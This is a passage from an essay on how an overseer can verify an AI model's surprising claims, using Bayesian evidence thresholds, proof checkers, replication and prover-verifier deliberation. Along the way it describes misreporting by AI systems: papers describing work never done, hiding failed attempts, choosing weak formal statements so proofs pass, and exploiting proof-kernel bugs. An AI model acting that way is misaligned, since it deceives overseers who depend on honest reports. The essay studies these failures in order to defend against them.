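Let p be the prior and q the confidence the overseer wants before accepting a claim. Setting the posterior odds in Bayes' rule to q/(1 − q) and solving for the likelihood ratio gives:

required likelihood ratio = [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − p)/p]

The first part is the odds the overseer wants to reach, which are 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The second is the odds against the claim before any evidence, which are 999 to 1 for the drug claim. The drug claim therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or 18,981.

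The following table uses q = 0.95 and repeated runs of the replication described earlier, which has 80% power and a 5% false-accept rate, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. It assumes that the replications are independent and that the assistant's own report provides no evidence.

| Prior | Required likelihood ratio | Passes needed | Confidence after those passes | Chance that a true claim passes every time |
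|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 2 | 99.6% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 171 | 2 | 96.6% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 1,881 | 3 | 97.6% | 51% |
| 0.001 | 18,981 | 4 | 98.5% | 41% |
| 1 in a million | about 19 million | 7 | 99.6% | 21% |

A claim with a prior of one in a million needs a likelihood ratio a million times larger than an even-odds claim does, but only five more passes. Each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 16, which is 4 bits of evidence, so the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the improbability, by one for every 4 bits. The drug claim needs about 10 bits to make up for its prior and another 4.2 to get from even odds to 95%, which takes four passes.

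Price relied on the same effect. According to *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013), he argued that Hume had underestimated what several independent witnesses could establish, because even fallible evidence can overcome great improbability as it accumulates. The argument depends on independence, so if the replications share an error, passing seven may be only slightly stronger evidence than passing one.

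As the last column shows, requiring an unbroken run of passes would reject 59% of true drug claims. The overseer can avoid most of this loss by counting failures as evidence too. A true claim fails this replication 20% of the time and a false one 95% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 and lowers the claim's log-odds by a little over 2 bits. A drug claim that fails once then needs five passes instead of four. On average, a true claim gains about 2.7 bits per replication and a false one loses about 1.9, so nearly all true claims would eventually be accepted if the overseer kept paying for replications.

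### Counting every attempt

These calculations assume that the overseer knows about every attempt. Suppose the assistant runs the replication in 20 ways, using different age groups and different measures of the disease, and submits only one that passed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a false claim passes at least once is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once in 20 attempts, but a false one often does too. Learning that at least one attempt passed therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, or 0.6 bits. An overseer who mistook that pass for a single planned replication would overstate the evidence tenfold.

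Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes the standard corrections. The formula above is exact for independent tests. Even if the tests overlap, the overall false-accept rate is at most the rate for each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. To keep the overall rate at or below 5% across 20 attempts, the overseer can therefore require a false-accept rate of 0.25% for each attempt. This will usually lower the power of each attempt.

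Testing many different claims may not require a further correction, because the prior may already account for the search. Suppose the assistant runs one replication on each of 1,000 drugs, of which one works. About 50 useless drugs will pass, but the 1.6% probability calculated earlier for a drug that passes once already accounts for them. An overseer who also divided the false-accept rate by 1,000 would correct for the same search twice. Grosso and colleagues make a related point about searches for particles of unknown mass, where one can either spread the prior over the possible masses at the start or correct the significance at the end. Neither approach helps an overseer who doesn't know how many times the assistant tried.

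### Five sigma and its critics

For decades, particle physicists have conventionally required an effect of five sigma, or five standard deviations, to claim a discovery. This corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, which is the probability of a random fluctuation at least that large if there is nothing new to find. Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, compares this to guessing 22 coin tosses correctly in a row.

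Physicists adopted the five-sigma threshold largely to correct for repeated attempts. In the 1960s, they looked for new particles as bumps in charts of their data. Grosso and colleagues recount a 1968 estimate by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. A computer program of the time tested physicists' judgment by hiding a real chart among 100 simulated ones. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated charts significant and dismissed his own.

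Lyons lists other reasons for caution. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared as physicists collected more data. Physicists may also underestimate systematic errors, which are faults in the measurement or analysis that more data won't average out. And most proposals for new physics are much less plausible than the established theory. Lyons argues against a single threshold because these factors all vary from one search to another.

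Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, objects that a fixed threshold violates the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He quotes a statistics textbook's advice that people who firmly believe a hypothesis should set a very low significance level for rejecting it. He doubts that experienced physicists apply five sigma automatically, and thinks they informally weigh their prior beliefs and the consequences of being wrong.

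Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Sigificance of 5σ*, had already suggested a graded set of thresholds as a basis for discussion. The table lists them in order of strictness. The "places to look" column gives his assessment of the look-elsewhere effect, which in some cases names what the physicists had to search over.

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Systematic errors | Sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
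| Single top quarks | No | Low | No | No | 3 |
| B<sub>s</sub> meson decaying to two muons | No | Low/medium | No | Medium | 3 |
| B<sub>s</sub> meson oscillations | Medium/low | Medium | Mass difference | No | 4 |
| Neutrino oscillations | Medium | High | Mixing angle, mass difference | No | 4 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Mass | Medium | 5 |
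| Higgs boson with nonzero spin | Yes | High | No | Medium | 5 |
| Dark matter, direct detection | Medium | High | Medium | Yes | 5 |
| Dark energy | Yes | Very high | Strength | Yes | 5 |
| Fourth generation of particles | Yes | High | Mass, decay mode | No | 6 |
| Supersymmetry | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Pentaquark | Yes | High/very high | Mass, decay mode | Medium | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
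| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | More than 8 |

These thresholds depend both on how surprising a claim is and, as with the lottery, on how easily a false result could look like the reported one. Lyons rated gravitational waves as unsurprising but suggested seven sigma, because a signal could arrive at any time and take many forms. The muon anomaly would be surprising, but he suggested only four sigma because the experiment measures a single quantity.

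In the 2026 review, Grosso and colleagues, including Lyons, recommend a smaller change. They would correct each result for the number of places searched and then apply five sigma to all searches for new physics. They accept that a lower threshold may be appropriate for processes that the established theory predicts.

An overseer can't put a number of sigmas straight into the formula for required evidence, because sigmas express a p-value, not a likelihood ratio. In an example from Lyons, the established theory predicts 1 event and a rival predicts 10. If physicists observe 10 events, the result is about five sigma, and the likelihood ratio favors the rival by about 1.2 million to 1. With ten times as much data, the theories predict 10 and 100 events. If physicists then observe 31, the result is again about five sigma, but 31 is so far below 100 that the likelihood ratio favors the established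 theory by about 120 million to 1.

Systematic error is another reason not to rely on sigmas alone. In 2011, physicists announced that they might have detected neutrinos traveling faster than light. The result was six sigma, meaning that chance alone would produce it about once in half a billion tries. Chandler (2012), in *Explained*, reported that most physicists still suspected an undetected error, but that most believed a 2.3-sigma hint of the Higgs boson because it fitted existing theory. The neutrino team later traced its result mainly to a badly connected fiber-optic cable. In July 2012, two experiments announced the discovery of a new particle, which was soon identified as a Higgs boson.

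If one experiment in 100 contains a hidden fault that would produce the same signal, the likelihood ratio of the result cannot exceed about 100, no matter how many sigmas the data reach. More data from the same equipment would have pushed the neutrino result past eight sigma without making it much more believable. An overseer who asks for stronger evidence therefore needs evidence that would expose the most likely error, and more of the same data may not do that.

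### Accumulating evidence automatically

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that uses AI agents to test hypotheses and add up the results. Its name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. For each hypothesis, POPPER tries to refute the opposite, or null, hypothesis that there is no effect. It works as follows:

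1. A design agent proposes a test based on something that should hold if there is no effect. If a gene has nothing to do with a disease, for instance, its activity should not differ between affected and unaffected cells. The agent sees descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves, so it can't pick a test because it already knows the result.
2. Another model rates whether the test really bears on the hypothesis, and POPPER discards the test if the rating is too low.
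3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ (kappa) is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the e-values so far. If the product reaches 1/α, where α (alpha) is the highest false-accept rate the user will allow, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, until it reaches a set limit.

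An e-value measures evidence. It can't be negative, and its average is at most 1 when there is no effect. Grosso and colleagues explain it as the money of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavorable, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10. This holds even if the gambler checks the total after every bet and stops at the best moment. POPPER can therefore check its total after every test without correcting for repeated looks.

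The drug replications can work the same way. If a drug is useless, each replication has a 5% chance of multiplying the evidence by 16 and a 95% chance of multiplying it by about 0.21, so the average multiplier is 1. The chance that the evidence for a useless drug ever reaches 18,981 is therefore at most 1 in 18,981, however many independent replications the overseer runs, as long as the overseer counts every result.

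Huang and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signaling protein. They set α at 0.1, so the product of the e-values had to reach 10. Their figures fit κ = 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value.

The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. The second looked for correlated gene activity across tissues. Its p-value of 0.0088 gave an e-value of 5.3 and raised the total to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value. The fourth examined rare genetic variants, and its p-value of 0.00047 gave an e-value of about 23. The final total was 30.78, well over 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The e-values from the other three tests multiply to about 61, so the published total makes sense only if the failed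 third test also halved it.

To measure false accepts, the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationships. On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false ones, close to or below the 10% limit. Its power was 64%, 58% and 59%. With Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, it accepted between 17% and 31% of false hypotheses. Without the model that screens out irrelevant tests, it accepted as many as 34%, so the statistical guarantee depends heavily on that model's judgment.

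The researchers also asked a language model to estimate the likelihood ratios directly. This method exceeded the 10% limit on two of the three sets, which suggests that an overseer shouldn't let an AI system decide how strong its own evidence is.

On one of the sets, Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who had or were pursuing PhDs. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. They found no significant difference in false accepts or power, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

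POPPER applies the same significance level (α) to every hypothesis, so it doesn't require stronger evidence for less probable claims. Its power and false-accept rates imply that it is about 6 or 7 times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. Acceptance would therefore raise the probability of the drug claim from 0.1% to only about 0.7%.

An e-value leaves out the prior, so the ZAP70 total of 30.78 doesn't mean that the hypothesis has posterior odds of 31 to 1 or a posterior probability of 97%. Some e-values are likelihood ratios, and an overseer can multiply those by the prior odds to get posterior odds. POPPER's formula uses only the p-value and leaves out how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, so its totals aren't likelihood ratios.

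An overseer could extend POPPER by lowering α as surprise increases. Since acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at least power/α when false accepts stay within the limit, the overseer would need:

α ≤ power × [(1 − q)/q] × [p/(1 − p)]

To reach 95% confidence in the drug claim with a power of 60%, the overseer would need an α of about 1 in 32,000, so the product of e-values would have to reach about 32,000 instead of 10. Four tests as strong as the best one for ZAP70 would be enough. Huang and colleagues found that the error rate stayed under control when they varied α, but they did not tie α to the prior, and they allowed at most five tests per hypothesis. With a threshold of 32,000 and so few tests, the power could fall well below 60%, and the overseer would then need an even lower α or more tests.

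## What kinds of evidence can an AI be asked for, and what does each rule out?

Running more tests helps only if they would catch the errors that a claim is likely to contain. A proof checker will catch an invalid step in a derivation, but not a theorem that leaves out half of what its author announced. A second laboratory will catch a loose cable in the first one's equipment, but not a mistake in a theory that both laboratories rely on. An overseer who needs 14 bits of evidence for the drug claim therefore also has to choose what kind to ask for. The main options are:

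| Evidence | What the assistant submits | Who runs the check | What a pass counts against | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and its full derivation | The overseer, with a proof checker | Gaps and invalid steps | The formal statement may differ from the claim |
| Recomputable result | An answer and the steps that reproduce it | Anyone with a computer | Miscalculated or invented results | The inputs may be false |
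| Prediction fixed in advance | A forecast, before anyone knows the outcome | The overseer, when the outcome arrives | Explanations fitted to known results | Another explanation may predict the same outcome |
| New experiment | A design | A laboratory or hospital | Differences that existed before the treatment | Chance, faulty equipment, misreported data |
| Independent replication | Full methods | A separate team | Flukes and the first team's own mistakes | Mistakes that both teams share |
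| Examination | An argument and answers to questions | A second model or an expert | Errors the examiner can recognize | Errors the examiner can't recognize |

### Machine-checked proof

In Lean, a proof-checking language, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical statement and its derivation as computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms or from something it has already verified. It rejects any derivation with a gap, however plausible the theorem or well written the argument. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are consistent, no false statement can pass, so a pass outweighs even a very low prior probability that the statement is true, as long as that probability is above zero.

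A checker can also confirm proofs too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof.

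The overseer has to run the checker, because an assistant's statement that its proof passed is only testimony. Running it can take a powerful machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes running out of memory while trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough to compile the code. The post's author had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files.

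Kernels sometimes have bugs, so programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean. Disagreements between them expose bugs that no kernel would catch alone (Lean, 2026). This works well against accidents but less well against an adversary. Lean's July 2026 release notes describe a bug that let a malicious program make the main kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers have fixed both bugs, but a system that benefits from false proofs would have reason to look for others.

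### Does the theorem match the claim?

A more common problem is that Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one the author announced. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

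A formal statement that is weaker than the claim is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. The proof then passes the overseer's check without establishing the claim. In OpenAI's October release, 290 papers came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

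Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for accidental mistakes, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove. It offers much less protection against a system that chose its definitions to make the proof easy.

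The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows what human experts can add. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never proved that its quantum version was well defined without approximations. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved this for the pure theory, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof is about a million lines of Lean, with a written version of 1,147 pages. The five outside physicists who assessed the proof said they did not claim to fully understand the written version.

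Lean had checked the derivation, so the mathematicians reviewing OpenAI's proof did not have to. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. A week later, they said they were satisfied. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered had been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had written stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission no proof checker would have detected.

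Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, still objected to the announcement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the description, was on the committee, which counts in favor of its judgment. But Woit is disputing which theorem the prize problem asks for, and running Lean again would not settle that.

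A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was wrong.

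They found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a substantially different proof. Hansen told Hindustan Times for its article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that the Lean code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference matters little to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to one who plans to reuse a step from the paper or reward the assistant for its explanation.

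A proof can do little to support the drug claim. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions about the patients, but not that the assumptions are true.

### Results that anyone can recompute

Some surprising claims are hard to discover but easy to confirm. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing digital communications, depend on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) did not explain the seeds it supplied for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a backdoor. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying to find it.

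Suppose an AI system reported that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock, and named the generator and the starting value.

The overseer could run the generator and compare its output with a published seed. Each seed is 160 bits long. If the system had searched 2⁵⁰ combinations of generator and starting value, or about a quadrillion, the chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident would be at most:

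2⁵⁰ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 1 in 2¹¹⁰

A match would therefore provide about 110 bits of evidence even after allowing for the search, far more than needed to overcome any reasonable doubt about the claim. The evidence would be just as strong if the overseer didn't trust the system at all, because the overseer could produce the match without relying on the system's word.

Recomputing the NSA's seeds from a clock value would make a backdoor much less plausible, because a clock gives far fewer possible starting values than there are possible seeds. We still wouldn't know why the NSA used those particular seeds. In principle, someone could have restarted the generator until it produced one with a useful weakness.

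Recomputation would be less helpful for the drug claim. If the assistant submitted its code and data, the overseer could rerun the analysis. This would expose a miscalculated or invented statistic, but a correct analysis of invented patient records would pass. Suppose a quarter of equally polished false reports contain a calculation error that a rerun would expose. The other three-quarters would pass, as would all the true reports, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.75, or about 1.3. The check would be stronger if the overseer obtained the records directly from the hospitals.

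### Predictions fixed in advance

The assistant could also predict what the overseer will find in records that neither of them has seen. The more improbable a correct prediction would be if the drug did nothing, the stronger the evidence it provides.

Suppose the assistant predicts that patients taking the drug will decline more slowly than similar patients who don't take it. If this happens 90% of the time when the drug works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Now suppose the assistant predicts that patients taking the drug will decline 20% to 30% more slowly. If this happens 60% of the time when the drug works and 1% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 60. The more precise prediction is less likely to succeed, but its success is much stronger evidence that the drug works.

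These figures apply only if the assistant makes the prediction before it has access to the outcome. Otherwise it can choose a range that fits the records, and the prediction will succeed whether or not the drug works. POPPER's design agent must likewise choose tests without seeing the data. The overseer should also decide in advance how to score the predictions, and keep a dated copy of each one so that the assistant can't report only its successes.

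A successful prediction can still have another explanation. Perhaps doctors prescribe the drug mainly to healthier patients, who would have declined more slowly anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is happening and that it would make the precise prediction succeed 60% of the time. The prediction would then succeed for a useless drug with probability:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%

The likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 8.7. The overseer should also be careful with predictions about anything the assistant can influence, because the assistant may be able to make them come true.

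### New experiments

An experiment can remove the alternative explanation that weakened the prediction. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, healthier patients are no more likely to receive it than sicker ones. Any difference in the groups' health before treatment is then due to chance, which a statistical test can account for. With enough patients, random assignment would restore the likelihood ratio in the example to about 60.

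The assistant can design the experiment, but someone else should run it and send the results directly to the overseer. Otherwise the overseer has only the assistant's account of what happened. Many of the AI-written papers in the Carnegie Mellon study described work that the system had not done.

Random assignment does not protect against faulty equipment, patients who drop out, or a result that holds only for the kind of people in the trial. Repeating the experiment with more patients would not fix these problems either, just as repeated measurements did not correct the equipment fault behind the faster-than-light neutrino result.

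Experiments are often slow and expensive, so an assistant may offer a simulation instead. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, suggest a way to compare the two:

effective cost = cost / decisiveness

Decisiveness is a number between 0 and 1. You et al. rate a careful proof as expensive but close to 1. A noisy study can be expensive and indecisive, while a simulation can be cheap but indecisive if it leaves out the relevant mechanism. Effective cost is cost divided by decisiveness, so a $1,000 simulation with a decisiveness of 0.01 has the same effective cost as an $80,000 experiment with a decisiveness of 0.8. This formula is a rough guide because it assumes that an overseer can make up for indecisive evidence by buying more of it. If a drug simulation leaves out how the liver breaks down the drug, running it a hundred more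 times won't correct the omission.

### Independent replication and shared errors

Replication protects against flukes and mistakes that only the first team made. Suppose two teams each run the replication from earlier examples, which has 80% power and a 5% false-accept rate. If their results are independent, two passes have a combined likelihood ratio of 16 × 16, or 256.

Now suppose that when a false claim passes the first replication, the second repeats the error 60% of the time and is otherwise independent. This could happen if both teams used records with the same mistaken diagnoses. The chance that a false claim passes both is:

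0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.031

If a true claim still passes both replications with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.031, or about 21. The second pass adds only about 0.4 bits instead of 4. Two passes would raise the probability of the drug claim to 2%, compared with 20% if the replications were independent.

Further passes could even weaken the evidence for a claim. If the 60% comes from a fault that affects every replication, a third pass would lower the likelihood ratio from 21 to 17, because a false claim that benefits from the fault will always pass again, while a true claim has a 20% chance of failing.

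AI systems can also make the same errors as each other, especially if they learned from similar data. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives figures for two checks on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. In the first, self-consistency, Sonnet answered each question eight times, and its answer passed if all eight agreed. In the second, prover-verifier deliberation, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet about its answer, which passed if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had not changed it.

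Of 40 wrong answers, self-consistency passed 12 and deliberation passed 13. Both checks passed 4 of the same answers, so each passed about a third of the wrong answers that the other had passed. Deliberation passed about a third of all wrong answers anyway, so a wrong answer that passed one check was hardly any more likely to pass the other.

The two checks were nearly independent, but neither was strong. The published counts imply a likelihood ratio of about 2 for passing either one and about 5 for passing both. With only four shared errors, the true overlap could be much higher or lower. The result also depends on the checks working differently, since one looked for agreement between answers and the other for weaknesses in an argument.

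Asking the same model again may reveal less. Sedoc and colleagues also tested a method that treated an answer as reliable if Sonnet kept it through criticism and repetition. The method classed 93% of answers as reliable, and these were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the rest, although the comparison is imprecise because the rest were so few. Sonnet usually chose the same answer twice, including on many questions it got wrong.

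Agreement between runs is harder to dismiss when the result is complicated. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) describes two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.8 that arrived at the same unusual formula while working on different parts of an economics problem. Koren says this raises confidence in the formula, and it probably does, since most random mistakes would have led to different formulas. But a mistake that this model tends to make could have led both runs to the same wrong formula.

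Repeated AI reviews can create false confidence in a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an attempt to prove a conjecture in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. A separate AI reviewer, OSVerify, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke it. The OpenAI systems may have had the same blind spots, or OSVerify may just have been a better reviewer. Either way, an overseer who counted the three clean reviews as independent would have been misled.

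The best protection is to choose replications that would go wrong for different reasons. For the drug claim, a laboratory test of the proposed mechanism might add more than a third analysis of similar patient records.

### Examination by a second model or an expert

An examiner reads the assistant's argument, asks questions and decides whether it is sound. This is often the only check available at short notice, but false arguments can still be as convincing as true ones.

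Explanations don't necessarily help people notice errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. If they were equally good at judging right and wrong answers, their approval had a likelihood ratio of about 5 without an explanation and about 4 with one. The study was too small to show that explanations do harm, but it found no sign that they helped these students.

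When AI judges had to answer immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. But the same judges reached 85% without an explanation when they could reason first. So an explanation may mainly help an examiner who hasn't worked on the problem independently.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that AI judges tended to have more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations came from more accurate models, mostly because those models' errors were harder to spot. Adding outside information reliably helped, while changing the style of an explanation or adding statements of confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they used an external fact-check.

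Prover-verifier deliberation tries to make an argument easier to examine by breaking it up. It works as follows:

1. One model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims that someone could check separately.
2. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
3. The prover responds to a challenge by defending the claim in more detail or changing its answer.
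4. This continues until the verifier reaches a verdict or the limit on rounds runs out, which counts as a rejection.

Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. They tested the method on GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions mentioned above, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-level questions. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of acceptance that their results imply.

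| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of other answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 1.7 |
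| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 0.7 |

Accepted answers were almost equally accurate in the first two rows, but acceptance was much stronger evidence of correctness in the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 94% of the questions correctly, so most of the answers Flash-Lite accepted would have been right even if it had accepted them at random. Flash-Lite accepted 3 of the 11 wrong answers, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 2 of 44 but also failed to accept nearly half of the correct ones.

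Sedoc and colleagues attribute Flash-Lite's weak results to leniency, because it challenged the prover for an average of only 1.9 rounds. When they replaced it with GPT-5.5-pro and allowed repeated attempts, the average rose to 14.3 rounds. The likelihood ratio was still only about 2.7, so persistence alone did not produce strong evidence.

In the last row, acceptance was evidence that the answer was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku had too little information to generate useful questions. It challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. This is a serious problem for the escalation rule because an overseer is most likely to need help with claims beyond the examiner's knowledge. Before relying on a verifier, the overseer should test it on questions of similar difficulty with known answers.

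The method also assumes that the prover is honestly defending its best answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) told the prover to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of these defenses. But they don't treat such results as a guarantee. In their theory, a question counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says in reply. The examiner also has to decide in advance how much evidence to require.

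Random selection is one way to meet this standard. Suppose the assistant has invented a quarter of the patient records behind the drug claim. If the overseer picks 24 records at random and compares them with the hospital's originals, the chance that all 24 are genuine is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant's persuasiveness doesn't change these odds, as long as it can't influence the selection or alter the originals. But if it has invented only one record in 100, all 24 will be genuine 79% of the time. Random checks therefore work best when a false claim would have to contain many separate errors.

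An examiner's objections can be more useful than their approval. It may be very difficult to decide whether a 100-page proof is correct, but an expert can often confirm a specific mistake once someone has pointed it out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI mathematics papers without using a formal proof checker and found significant mistakes in every one that OpenAI's own models had missed.

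*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, but that the papers' main conclusions survived revision. An overseer who rejected every claim with a flawed argument would have rejected all 11. It would be better to return the paper to the assistant with the objection and withhold acceptance until the assistant has repaired the argument.

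## Should the overseer's own expectations define surprise?

The prior of 1 in 1,000 for the drug claim is the overseer's estimate. A pharmacologist who knew the drug well might have started at 1 in 10. To reach 95% confidence, the overseer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18,981, while the pharmacologist would need only 171. Anyone who applies the escalation rule therefore has to decide whose prior to use, and the overseer's own is the obvious candidate.

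### The case for the overseer's prior

The overseer has to act on the claim and answer for the result. Suppose the assistant also puts the prior at 1 in 10 and supplies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171. The assistant then calculates a 95% chance that the drug will work. An overseer who started at 1 in 1,000 and has no other information should be about 15% confident. If they accepted the claim anyway, they would be paying for a clinical trial they expected to fail.

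The overseer could reasonably move toward the assistant's prior if they had grounds to trust it, such as a record of similar estimates that proved accurate. The assistant's estimate would then be further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Without such a record, the estimate is weak evidence, because an assistant could get a claim accepted with less support by calling it unsurprising.

The overseer may also have information that no model has, such as word of an unpublished failed trial or the knowledge that one hospital in the data records its diagnoses carelessly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of such an advantage when they reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. There, people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either the model or people working alone. But on factual questions, they were less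 likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That advantage would shrink as models gain more of the information people have.

### Ignorance, motives and influence

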